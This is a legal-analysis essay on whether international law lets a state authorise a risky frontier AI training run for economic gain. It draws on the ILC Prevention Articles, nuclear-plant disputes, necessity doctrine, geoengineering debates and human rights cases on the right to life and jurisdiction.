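Factor (b) is the best textual support for the balancing view, because the importance of an activity would hardly matter if Article 3 had already fixed every precaution. The history of the topic also supports this view. Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur, wanted governments to negotiate over dangerous activities without accusing each other of breaking the law. His 1982 outline listed factors for balancing interests, and skipping one of its procedural steps would not by itself have given anyone a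 right of action. As late as 1996, a draft published by the United Nations described prevention as lying "outside the field of State responsibility", the law on wrongful acts.

By 2001 the Commission had accepted that a state could be responsible for breaching its duty of prevention. It had asked governments about this in 1998, and its special rapporteur, Pemmaraju Rao, collected their answers. His *Second report on international liability for injurious consequences* (Rao, 1999) records that the United Kingdom and Austria thought a breach could engage state responsibility, while China thought a state incurred no liability until damage occurred. Guatemala observed that a state that failed in its duty would be committing a prohibited act.

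China, Cuba, Egypt and India also wanted environment and development to have equal weight, which fits the balancing view. However, they argued partly as poor countries that were willing to take precautions but lacked the means, and a rich state with a frontier AI developer can't make that argument.

Some delegations worried that negotiating a balance would dilute due diligence. According to the International Law Commission's record of its 2000 debate, Rao replied that the article on factors (Article 12 in the draft the Commission adopted in 1998, later Article 10) "merely defined the obligation in a mutually acceptable manner" and did not subtract from it. B would quote this reply to show that the balance can't excuse a risk. But A could quote it too, because if the balance defines the obligation, it helps determine how much prevention A owes.

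Alan Boyle, a British international lawyer, gave the fixed-duty view a firmer basis in 1990. He argued that a state that fails to take due care already acts unlawfully, even if the factory it should have regulated is lawful, so the Commission didn't need a separate topic for the consequences of lawful activities. He feared the project would weaken existing law. A similar suggestion in the Commission's 2000 debate was to ask whether the state of origin would breach an obligation to the state that suffered the harm, whatever the activity's status.

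Julio Barboza, who succeeded Quentin-Baxter, proposed an outright limit in 1990. His draft article would have required a state to refuse authorisation if an assessment showed that the harm could not be avoided or adequately compensated, unless the operator proposed a less harmful alternative. That would have given B a strong argument, since nobody can adequately compensate for mass death. The draft articles on prevention that the United Nations listed in 1993 included one on "Factors involved in a balance of interests" but none on prohibiting an activity. The final text has no such limit either, so B has to derive one from due diligence.

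### The same dispute over rivers

Water lawyers have argued for decades about a nearly identical problem, which is whether the main rule is that no state may cause significant harm or that each state may make equitable use of a shared river. Egypt has farmed with Nile water for thousands of years, while Ethiopia, upstream, built its largest dam only recently. If preventing harm comes first, Egypt's established use could block almost anything Ethiopia builds, but under equitable use Egypt may have to accept some loss so that Ethiopia can have electricity.

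The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention requires states to use shared watercourses equitably and reasonably (Article 5) and to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm (Article 7). If harm still occurs, the state that caused it must try to eliminate or reduce it, with due regard for equitable use, and discuss compensation where appropriate. Many lawyers conclude that equitable use takes priority, and that a state can therefore lawfully cause some significant harm. Since Article 10 of the Prevention Articles comes from this convention, A could argue that the same is true of AI.

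But the Commission also drafted the water articles, and in its 1994 commentary on them it considered any use that causes significant harm to human health and safety to be inherently inequitable and unreasonable. So even in water law, where balancing has its best support and the states share a resource, the Commission did not expect a large economic benefit to justify killing people downstream. However, the Commission was writing about harm, and A would point out that it is only imposing a risk.

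### State A's best case

A would start from the fact that the International Law Commission, in drafting the articles, defined risk to include a low probability of disaster. The Commission expressly covered activities with "an exceptionally high level of danger", and gave nuclear energy and outer space as fields where special rules often apply. The articles apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit, so if a small chance of disaster made an activity unlawful, they would not cover the dangerous activities the Commission meant to include.

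If consultations fail, the articles let the state of origin proceed even when the danger is grave. No factor has priority, so A could say that severity is one consideration among several. It would also cite Rao, who told the Commission in 2000 that none of the authorities he had surveyed thought a failure of due diligence made an activity prohibited.

This last point gives A only limited help, because a state must still end its breach even though the breach doesn't make the activity unlawful in general. In the debate that Rao summarised, the Czech Republic noted that a state which breached its duty without causing damage would have to cease its wrongful conduct. If A had breached its duty by letting its developer work without monitoring, it could end the breach by requiring a monitor. But if A had authorised a run that nobody can make safe enough, it would have to stop the run. It could authorise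 a safer one later, but that wouldn't help the developer this year.

A's better argument is that it hasn't breached any obligation. Due diligence doesn't require a guarantee of safety. A would say that it has made its best efforts to minimise the risk, and that the remaining 1 per cent is the kind of risk the articles leave to the state of origin.

B could reply that A can reduce the risk to zero by not training the model. Taken literally, that argument would forbid every dangerous activity, which the drafters clearly didn't want. So somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and it is hard to see how they could do this without considering the activity's purpose. The Swiss judges who accepted some danger from a shooting range considered its purpose. This is a problem for a strict version of the fixed-duty view, but B can avoid it by conceding that benefits matter for ordinary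 risks while denying that they matter for a substantial chance of mass death.

### What nuclear plants near borders show

States' long tolerance of nuclear reactors close to their borders is probably A's best evidence. The dispute over the Ostrovets plant in Belarus shows how far that tolerance extends.

Belarus built two Russian-designed reactors of about 1,200 megawatts each near Ostrovets, roughly 20 kilometres from Lithuania and 50 from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital and largest city. Russia lent most of the money. Belarus wanted to rely less on imported gas and would get nearly all the benefit, while a serious accident could force Lithuania to evacuate Vilnius.

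Lithuania complained in 2011 under the Espoo Convention, the treaty on assessing environmental effects across borders. In 2019 the parties to the convention found that Belarus had breached it by not properly explaining in its assessment why it preferred Ostrovets to other possible sites. But they did not order Belarus to move the plant, and Belarus connected the first reactor to the grid in November 2020 and the second in 2023. Lithuania passed a law declaring the plant a threat to its national security, stopped buying Belarusian electricity and stocked up on iodine tablets.

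A would see its position as similar to Belarus's. Belarus imposed a small chance of a very serious accident on an unwilling neighbour, mainly for its own economic benefit. The parties to the treaty criticised how Belarus had chosen the site, but no court or treaty body held that it had to give up the plant. Other governments have also built reactors near borders, and their neighbours have protested but rarely claimed that international law forbids such plants altogether.

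The practice supports A only for risks of a similar size. In 1999, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set a target for existing reactors that implies a large release of radioactivity less than about once in 100,000 years of operation. One reactor at that target would have to run for about 1,000 years to reach A's 1 per cent risk. The harm would also be much greater, since A's evaluators fear tens of millions of deaths. A group of UN agencies and affected governments estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Estimates for the wider population are higher and disputed.

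States also tolerate nuclear risk from their neighbours partly because they have consented to it. Most states with reactors have joined the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires them to consult neighbours that a new plant is likely to affect. States that impose nuclear risks on each other also have some reason to tolerate them. Lithuania, for example, ran its own Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina, close to Belarus, until 2009. Most countries lack this reason to tolerate AI risk from State A, because they have no frontier developer and impose no comparable risk in return.

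Ostrovets therefore shows that states may impose some risk of grave harm for an ordinary economic purpose, but not that the permitted risk grows without limit as the purpose becomes more profitable.

### State B's best case

B would begin with the standard of care. According to the International Law Commission, the higher the degree of "inadmissible harm", the greater the duty of care. "Inadmissible" suggests that a state may not cause some harms at all, although the Commission doesn't list them. If the duty keeps rising with severity, a severe enough harm may require more care than the developer can provide. B would argue that a state that can't provide the care an activity requires shouldn't authorise it.

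The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion supports this step. The Court advised that a state's failure to take appropriate action against greenhouse gas emissions, including by granting licences for fossil fuel exploration, may be a wrongful act. Oil exploration is generally lawful and often profitable, so the opinion shows that a state can break the law by authorising a lawful business. However, the Court identified the failure to act as the breach and did not declare fossil fuels unlawful.

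A also can't argue under factor (a) that it could repair the harm, because the harm would be irreparable. The Commission preferred prevention partly because compensation often can't restore what existed before. In the debate that Rao summarised, Bangladesh went further and held that a state which permits hazardous activities must be presumed able to take care of the consequences. No state could do that after extinction, or even after tens of millions of deaths abroad.

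B could also object to A comparing its gain with each state's loss separately. Article 10(b) refers to harm to "the State likely to be affected", in the singular. If A consults 190 states separately and each faces an expected loss of $100 billion, A's gain of $10 trillion is 100 times any one state's loss, but their combined loss is $19 trillion. The Commission accepted that an activity may affect several states, so a sensible balance would add their losses together. Still, it expected most of the activities it covered to involve "a few States", and it never explained how to weigh one state's gain against harm to nearly every other state.

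A's knowledge of the danger also counts against it. During the Commission's 2000 debate, someone noted that a duty of due diligence might seem to exclude intentional or reckless conduct. Rao answered that a state's intention was irrelevant under the articles. He was probably right, because it would make little sense to hold a careless government to a stricter rule than a reckless one. A government that authorises the run after reading its evaluators' estimate of 1 per cent is knowingly exposing people to a danger they refused to accept.

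Recent work on a related duty leaves out economic benefit. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) is a resolution by a private association of international lawyers, with Jutta Brunnée as one of its two rapporteurs. Like the Prevention Articles, it counts a low probability of disaster as a risk. It lists what determines the standard of care:

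- the probability and degree of the risk
- scientific knowledge and technological information
- the technologies available
- international rules and standards
- each state's capabilities and resources

The profit a state expects from the activity isn't on the list. The resolution also requires states to take precautionary measures against serious or irreversible harm and to consult each other about preventing harm, but it doesn't direct them to balance their interests.

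This supports B's position but doesn't decide the matter. The resolution is not binding, its list is not exhaustive, and it covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. No state owns those areas, so there may be less reason to weigh one country's development against another's protection. Still, it would be strange if a state could use its profits to justify endangering people in Lithuania but not to justify endangering fish on the high seas.

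### Does sovereignty exclude "manifestly excessive" harm?

If B wants a limit that no benefit can remove, it might look to Foster's *Due Regard for Future Generations?* (2024), which suggests that the no-harm rule may require states to avoid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on others. Although the phrase sounds suited to catastrophes, its sources are much more modest.

Costa Rica had a treaty right to navigate the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, and it objected to Nicaragua's rules on matters such as inspections and visas. In 2009, the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua could regulate the traffic if its rules were reasonable, meaning that their negative impact on Costa Rica's right must not be manifestly excessive. The court upheld several of the rules but not the visa requirement.

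The other main source is a 2023 judgment about American laws that let people with court awards against Iran collect the money from Iranian companies. A 1955 treaty barred the United States and Iran from taking unreasonable measures against each other's companies. The Court held that a measure is unreasonable when its harm is "manifestly excessive in relation to the purpose pursued", and found the American laws unreasonable on this ground.

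Foster concedes that neither case concerned the no-harm rule, but argues that both show how the Court understands sovereignty. On her account, Nicaragua's power to regulate the river came from its sovereignty rather than the treaty, and the Court still required it to act reasonably. She finds similar limits in older arbitrations, including one from 1910 about British control of fisheries that American boats had a treaty right to use. She infers from these decisions that a state must have "due regard" for others, and that this might require it to reach an acceptable result, whereas due diligence requires only proper efforts.

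The argument is reasonable, but each step makes it slightly weaker support for B. In the river and fisheries cases, a treaty gave the affected state a specific right. The effects were also already happening, so nobody had to decide when a mere chance of harm becomes excessive. Foster presents the minimum as a possibility and is mainly interested in future generations threatened by climate change.

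The Court asked whether the impact was excessive in relation to the purpose, which creates a further problem for B because this test compares harm with benefit. A could accept the test and reply that a trillion-dollar purpose justifies a larger impact than a less valuable purpose would. The impact must also be "manifestly" excessive, which leaves the acting state a good deal of room.

Even so, the worst cases would fail the test. A state that accepted a substantial chance of killing tens of millions of people abroad for higher profits would struggle to call that proportionate. B can use the phrase to make a respectable argument by analogy, but no court has yet applied it as a rule to danger across borders.

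### If a rival would build it anyway

A might answer that B's objection is pointless because, if A stops, a less careful state will build the same model and B's people will face the same danger or a worse one.

International law doesn't usually let a state excuse its failure to prevent harm by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered Serbia's duty to prevent genocide in Bosnia, which is also a duty of due diligence. It held that a state can't escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. The Court warned that it wasn't laying down a rule for every duty of prevention, but its reasoning applies well to AI. If each leading state could excuse itself by pointing to the others, none would have a duty to prevent harm, and states that don't build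 AI would have no protection.

The Court's climate opinion supports the same conclusion. Although many countries cause climate change together, the Court held that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each one that has acted wrongfully. A also could not justify its run as retaliation. A state may sometimes break an obligation to a rival to make that rival comply with the law, but this doesn't permit A to endanger B, which has done nothing wrong.

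The rival may still affect the size of the risk. Suppose A's model carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and the rival's carries 2 per cent. If A's success leads the rival to give up, the danger falls from 2 per cent to 1. A's run would then be a preventive measure, and B would be better off if A went ahead. But if both states finish their models, and the dangers are independent, the total rises to about 3 per cent.

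A would therefore need evidence that its run makes the rival less likely to proceed. The run might well make the rival more likely to proceed, since governments often speed up when they see a competitor gaining. A would also have to show that it had tried to reach an agreement. Article 4 requires the states concerned to cooperate in good faith, and a government that has never offered its rival a joint limit can't credibly say that the rival left it no choice. The protocol that the United States and China planned in 2026 suggests that talks between leading states are at least possible.

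This argument also has little to do with economic benefit. If A's real reason for building the model is that it can do so more safely than its rival, it should accept conditions that keep the model safe, including outside testing and a slower schedule. If A insists on selling the model immediately, it is again relying on profits to justify the risk.

### Necessity

As a last resort, a state might admit that it is breaching its duty but plead necessity, as Hungary did in the Danube locks case. The conditions are in Article 25 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a separate text from the Prevention Articles. The state must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and have no other way to protect that interest. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community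 as a whole. A state can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation.

A state's wish to become richer doesn't meet these conditions, because forgoing a gain isn't a peril. An economic collapse might be one. After Argentina's financial crisis of 2001, foreign investors brought claims over its emergency measures, and arbitral tribunals disagreed about whether necessity excused those measures. But Argentina was trying to stop a disaster at home, and its measures cost investors money without endangering anyone's life abroad.

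Hungary's failure suggests that A would also fail if it claimed that falling behind in AI threatens its survival, though this is a better argument than economic benefit. The International Law Commission notes that the International Court of Justice thought other means could deal with the vague peril Hungary described. The fear that a rival might one day dominate A seems at least as vague, and A could first try negotiation, defence spending or controls on chip exports.

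The condition about other states' interests is the greatest obstacle. The survival of B's population is surely an essential interest. A could object that a 1 per cent chance of disaster doesn't "seriously impair" that interest, since B will probably be unharmed. But the Commission explained that the interest a state relies on must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not just from that state's own point of view. A's survival would hardly outweigh that of every other state.

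The best authority for a state making this argument is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court could not conclude whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the president's casting vote decided it. The opinion leaves open whether a state may do something catastrophic to survive an attack, which gives little support to the claim that a state may risk a catastrophe to increase its income.

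### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a fairer test of the balancing view because its intended benefit is global. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. A state that did this could tell its neighbours that they would gain from the cooling too, but A can't say that about most of its developer's profits.

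The dangers are also global. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) mentions disrupted monsoons and damage to the ozone layer. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would jump, so people might have to keep it going for centuries.

Sulyok describes several ways to interpret the duty of prevention. The strictest interpretation prohibits a state from deploying the technology unless the state can exclude significant harm across borders. A moderate interpretation allows deployment with legal safeguards, such as impact assessment and openness. The most lenient allows deployment despite the side effects, as long as the state tries to limit them and deals with the harm afterwards. She rejects the lenient interpretation because it abandons prevention, and she finds strong arguments that deployment would be unlawful.

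She uses AI laws to illustrate two of these approaches. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices outright because their risks are unacceptable. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI allows development that is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act shows that banning particular uses is workable, but its list of prohibited practices doesn't include training a very capable model.

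Sulyok's case for a ban is stronger for geoengineering than for frontier AI, because it relies partly on evidence that geoengineering's side effects are foreseeable or even inevitable. She cites the remark in the Bosnian genocide case that a state can't have met a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part. A would answer that its run has a 99 per cent chance of harming nobody. Sulyok also acknowledges that no court had found a breach of the duty without actual harm. The 2025 climate opinion, issued two months after she published, strengthened her position by tying the duty to the risk.

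Supporters of geoengineering can argue, as A mostly cannot, that inaction also endangers other states, because people in hot countries may die from the heat if governments refuse to cool the planet. But the United Nations list of draft articles from 1993 included one called "Non-transference of risk or harm". Similarly, under the law of the sea, a state may not fight marine pollution by moving the hazard elsewhere or turning one type of pollution into another. Cooling one region by disrupting another's rainfall would transfer harm in much the same way. The final Prevention Articles don't contain this rule, but it is sensible to be suspicious of states that choose who will bear a danger.

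So far, the promise of a shared benefit from solar geoengineering hasn't persuaded many of the states at risk. Switzerland proposed further research at a UN meeting in February 2024 and withdrew the proposal after African countries objected. In December 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment across the European Union. These are political positions and don't prove that deployment is illegal. But states that object even to research on cooling the whole planet are unlikely to accept a risk of mass death to enrich another country.

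Sulyok's discussion of treaties may be the most useful part for AI. States that favour spraying could sign a treaty that permits it, but a treaty can't oblige states that haven't consented to it to put up with the effects. Similarly, the United States and China could agree on how much AI risk they were willing to accept from each other, but they couldn't accept that risk on Australia's behalf.

### How settled the answer is

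Economic benefit clearly doesn't exempt A from due diligence. A must first take every appropriate measure it can, and must consult B in good faith however profitable the run is. It is nearly as clear that a plea of necessity would fail if A's only reason was to become richer. The argument about rivals is a weak excuse, though a court might consider it when estimating how much danger A's own run adds.

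Whether A may proceed once it has done all this remains arguable. Nuclear practice suggests that it could if the chance of disaster were extremely small, and in that case the importance of the activity probably does count. If the chance is 1 per cent, with tens of millions of lives at stake and no consent from the affected states, B has the better argument. The duty of care rises with the severity of the possible harm, nobody could repair this harm, and no court or government practice shows a state lawfully imposing so large a danger for profit. But the articles set no threshold between these cases, and a careful lawyer could still defend A.

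The International Court of Justice is unlikely to settle this question in a judgment, because it can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. But the UN General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion without either country's consent, as it did on climate change.

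## Do the human rights of people abroad limit what can be traded for economic gain?

The Prevention Articles balance State A's interests against State B's, so B's government can accept a risk on its people's behalf. Human rights law protects each person separately, so a resident of B has a right to life that her government can't trade away. Under some treaties, she can bring a complaint against a state herself.

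The right to life is also unusually hard to set aside. In an emergency, governments may suspend many rights, such as freedom of assembly. But the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights doesn't let them suspend the right to life. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't either, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. If a government can't suspend the right to life even in a national emergency, it could hardly do so to increase its income.

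But a right that no government can suspend may still have limits. The Covenant prohibits only "arbitrary" deprivation of life, so A could argue that a small risk, taken for a good reason, isn't arbitrary.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

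The professors start from the precautionary principle. Treaties on climate change, chemicals, biotechnology and the sea all apply it, and world trade rules let governments restrict food imports on incomplete evidence. From this, the professors infer that precaution is a general principle of international law and not only an environmental one. They conclude that a state must act on serious scientific warnings about AI before anyone has proved them. They would also like developers to prove that a model is safe before selling it, but concede that this reading of precaution doesn't yet have enough international support.

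The professors next connect precaution to the right to life. The right forbids a government's agents to kill arbitrarily, but private companies build most frontier AI, and human rights treaties don't bind companies directly. So the professors rely on a state's positive duty to protect people from threats that others create. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, applies this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and considers that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The duty also covers diseases and natural disasters, so the professors conclude that it would cover an AI system that nobody controls. A state would have to assess the danger, regulate how companies license, operate and supervise the technology, and make them take practical steps to protect the public.

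The professors then extend the duty to people in other countries, relying mainly on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

Finally, they answer critics who think AI's benefits outweigh a speculative danger. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that regulation would delay extraordinary and certain benefits because of a risk whose existence experts dispute, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precaution would slow economic growth. The professors reply that the Rio Declaration requires precautions to be cost-effective, not to pass a cost-benefit test. A government must look for the cheapest way to make people safe, but it needn't show that their safety is worth more than the profits it forgoes. They add that Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis cites, makes an exception for catastrophes.

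The distinction is sound, but it helps only after somebody has decided how safe people should be. Suppose B wants A to cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 1 in a million. Cost-effectiveness requires A to use the cheapest method that meets this target, but it doesn't show that the target is right. If the only such method is to cancel the training run, A has no cheaper option, and McGinnis's question about the lost benefits arises again.

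### The weakest steps

Several authorities cited in the professors' footnotes doubt that precaution applies so widely. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A trade panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who believes that precaution obliges states to act against serious environmental threats, argued in 2007 that general international law limits it to the environment.

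The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has been more sympathetic. In 2011 its seabed chamber noted a trend towards making precaution customary law, and held that states fail to exercise due diligence if they disregard plausible signs of danger. The case concerned mining and the marine environment, so it provides weaker support for extending precaution to AI. But if due diligence already requires states to act on plausible warnings, the professors could base their argument on that duty without settling whether precaution is customary law.

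Their evidence on the right to life has gaps too. When somebody complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. The professors consider this too narrow for threats to society as a whole. They cite cases about dangerous activities, including a rubbish tip in Istanbul, in which the duty to protect life covered dangers that had not yet materialised. But the court ruled on the tip after a methane explosion killed 39 people there, and an expert report had warned the authorities of that danger two years earlier, in much more specific terms than warnings about frontier AI.

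In 2022, the Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Australia's Torres Strait Islands in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture. But it didn't find a violation of their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. State A could use the same reasoning if it had years to improve its safeguards. The argument is weaker if the danger begins with a training run that State A is about to authorise.

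The professors' argument about proportionality also doesn't establish enough to support their conclusion. They write that no purpose could justify AI development if it ended in human extinction. Few people would disagree, but A is proposing to accept a chance of extinction, not extinction itself. A cure for cancer, for example, might justify a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, even though it couldn't justify killing everyone.

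### Does the right to life protect people in other countries?

Before a resident of B can rely on any of this, she has to show that A owes her a duty. Most human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means its territory. She lives in B, where A has no police or soldiers.

The best support for her claim is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' advisory opinion *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017). Colombia requested it because it feared large construction projects would damage the Caribbean. The court held that a person abroad can fall within a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls an activity on its territory and that activity harms the person. The American Society of International Law's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights' Advisory Opinion on the Environment* describes this as a new test for environmental cases. Control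 would be easy to show, since A can refuse to authorise the run, but causation is harder to establish before any harm has occurred.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted nearly the same test in *Sacchi* (2021). Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, had complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee accepted that a state can owe duties to children abroad if it controls the source of emissions that foreseeably harm them. But it rejected the complaint because the children had not first gone to the national courts.

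The Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life is more relevant to AI because it isn't limited to the environment. It says states should make sure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad whom those activities affect directly and foreseeably. None of these three documents is binding.

In July 2025 the Inter-American Court issued another advisory opinion, on the climate emergency. A narrow majority held that the ban on conduct that could irreversibly upset the balance of shared ecosystems is a peremptory norm. States can't set aside peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and torture, even by treaty, so no economic benefit could justify breaking one. But this norm protects ecosystems, so it may not cover an engineered pandemic that could kill most people and leave forests intact. It would be strange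 to give ecosystems absolute protection and people less, but the International Court of Justice did not call the duty of prevention peremptory in its own climate opinion later that month.

The strongest authority against the resident of B is the European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others over climate change. The judges accepted much of their case, agreeing that states control the emissions from their territory, that those emissions harm people who have no vote there, and that climate change is an existential problem for humanity.

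The judges nevertheless held unanimously that none of the other countries had jurisdiction over the six. Under the European Convention, a state must normally control the person herself, not just her interests. Otherwise almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could bring a claim against any member state. The judges also found that the Prevention Articles distinguish an activity in one state from its effects in another, without bringing the victims under the first state's jurisdiction. On this view, if A breaches the no-harm rule, the claim belongs to B rather than to its residents.

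Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) finds the outcome consistent with earlier cases but doubts that it was inevitable, since the court sent the case to its Grand Chamber and disposes of obviously hopeless claims in summary proceedings instead. Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) agrees that the decision followed precedent, but sees a gap in protection and an inconsistency with the approach of the Inter-American Court and the child rights committee.

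The resident of B could try to distinguish her case. The Strasbourg judges expressly left aside "more localised transboundary environmental harm". They also stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming and transport, and generally cannot be traced to particular dangerous installations. A's training run, by contrast, is about as easy to locate as a chemical works. But its victims could be anywhere, and the judges worried most about the prospect of unlimited claimants, so her claim would probably fail in Strasbourg as well.

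She would have a better argument for changing the rule. The judges thought their decision left nobody unprotected, because every state has to deal with its own share of emissions. Portugal can at least regulate Portuguese power stations, but B has no frontier developer, so nothing it requires of its own companies would stop A's model.

The United States interprets its duties even more narrowly. The Covenant covers people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and since 1995 the American government has maintained that a person must meet both conditions. The Human Rights Committee rejects that reading, as did the International Court of Justice in 2004, when it advised that the Covenant can apply to a state's acts abroad. But that opinion concerned Israel's conduct in territory it occupied, so it doesn't settle whether the Covenant protects someone in a country where the United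 States exercises no authority.

Other treaties help her little against the two leading AI powers. The United States has never ratified the American Convention or the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and China has signed but not ratified the Covenant. The European Convention binds the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but a claim under it would again be subject to *Duarte Agostinho*.

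Residents of the state of origin can avoid this problem. The United States doesn't deny that it has a duty to respect the right to life of people in Ohio, and a measure that protected them from a global catastrophe would also protect Australians. But Ohio residents would struggle to enforce that duty, because the United States ratified the Covenant on the basis that American courts couldn't apply it directly, and it hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee.

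### Night flights and mudslides

Even people whom a treaty clearly protects can lose a case on economic grounds. In *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), people who lived near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights ruined their sleep. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home but allows restrictions for a country's economic well-being.

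By 12 votes to 5, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8. The majority thought it reasonable to assume that night flights helped the economy, although Britain had no specific figures for the cost of ending particular flights. Britain had also limited the flights, studied their effects and consulted the public. Only 2 to 3 per cent of the affected population were especially sensitive to the noise, and they could move away without financial loss because house prices had not suffered. However, the Court found by 16 votes to 1 that the residents had lacked an effective remedy, because British courts at the time could not properly examine whether the night-flight scheme was a justified limit on their rights.

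Five judges would have found that Britain had violated Article 8. They thought that people need good health to enjoy private life, and that a general appeal to the national economy was not enough. They noted that the economic evidence came from aviation industry reports, and that Britain had not shown it had explored alternatives such as more distant airports.

The majority's relaxed approach to evidence of economic benefit would help A. But most of the majority's other reasons don't apply to a catastrophic AI risk. People can't move away from a global danger, A hasn't consulted the residents of other countries, and the possible harm is death rather than lost sleep.

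The court is stricter when a danger is lethal. In July 2000, mudslides hit the Russian town of Tyrnauz after the authorities had left a damaged protective dam unrepaired despite warnings. In *Budayeva and Others v Russia* (2008), the judges allowed Russia a broad choice of protective measures but held that it had not done enough. They unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to life, according to Housing Rights Watch's *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*.

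The judges considered cost in this case too. They recognised that the right to life can't impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a state, and that governments have to set priorities. They added that states get more leeway when the danger is natural than when it comes from human activity, so A would get less than Russia did. In the Istanbul case, the judges said Turkey could have installed a system to extract the methane without straining its resources excessively.

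In *Hatton*, the judges weighed what Britain gained from the flights. In the two cases about deaths, they considered what protection would have cost. The rubbish tip was useful to Istanbul, but they didn't ask whether cheap waste disposal was worth the danger. Of the factors in Article 10 of the Prevention Articles, the cost of prevention, part of factor (e), still matters when the right to life is at stake, but the importance of the activity, factor (b), counts for little. The wording of the European Convention supports this, because its article on the right to life doesn't mention economic well-being.

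### A small chance of mass death

A would object that its run probably won't hurt anyone, whereas people had already died in Tyrnauz and Istanbul. It could cite decisions about nuclear risks, where the possible harm was enormous but unlikely.

In 1993 the Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint by more than 6,000 people about plans to station nuclear-armed cruise missiles in the Netherlands, holding that the plans had neither violated their right to life nor created an imminent prospect of a violation. Four years later, in *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland*, people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to hear their objections to extending the plant's licence. The European Court ruled against them because they had not shown that the plant exposed them to a grave, specific and imminent danger. *Balmer-Schafroth* was about access to a court, not the right to life, and the Human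 Rights Committee has since stopped requiring threats to be imminent. But both decisions suggest that a remote chance of disaster isn't enough for such a claim to succeed.

Considering each person's rights separately can also make a widespread risk look small. Suppose A's run carries a 1 per cent chance of killing 50 million of the 7.9 billion people abroad. Each of them then faces roughly a 1 in 16,000 chance of death. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so an average person's yearly chance of dying that way is more than twice as high. The Human Rights Committee lists traffic accidents among the threats that states must address, but it does not expect them to ban cars. A court that considered only one resident's risk might treat A's run in the same way. The resident's government could make a stronger case, because the same risk amounts to about 1,700 expected deaths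 in a country with Australia's population.

The comparison with driving has limits. Most people at risk on the roads also benefit from them, and governments can learn from each crash. A catastrophe would kill its victims all at once and might leave too few doctors and officials to help the survivors. Judges also don't have to consider applicants one by one. In the Istanbul case, they expected Turkey to make the tip safe for everyone who lived beside it.

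The quality of the warning may therefore matter more than the size of each person's risk. If independent evaluators give A's government a reasoned estimate of a 1 per cent risk from a particular model, the case resembles the Istanbul tip, where officials had an expert report and did too little. If the warning rests on a general worry about advanced AI, and careful tests have found no sign of the danger, the nuclear decisions are the better guide.

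### A floor or a stricter balance?

The right to life guarantees a minimum level of protection to the people it covers. State A must investigate the danger, regulate the developer and require practical, affordable protection, even if the model is profitable. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's position is well supported on this point, even if precaution is not a general principle of law.

Above that floor, judges still weigh the cost of protection and leave governments a choice of methods, but they give a state's profits much less weight than Article 10 does. No human rights court has decided whether a state must forbid a useful activity when no precaution can make it safe enough. If the chance of mass death is substantial, A would find it hard to show that taking that chance for money isn't arbitrary, because not training the model is a less harmful option. If the chance is extremely small, judges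 would probably allow the training, partly because it is useful.

For people abroad, the answer depends on who hears the case. The Inter-American Court's test could cover B's residents, but the Strasbourg court would probably exclude them, and the United States would certainly try to. B's government can still cite the right to life when arguing how much care A owes under the no-harm rule, but in most cases B's residents can't yet enforce that right against A.
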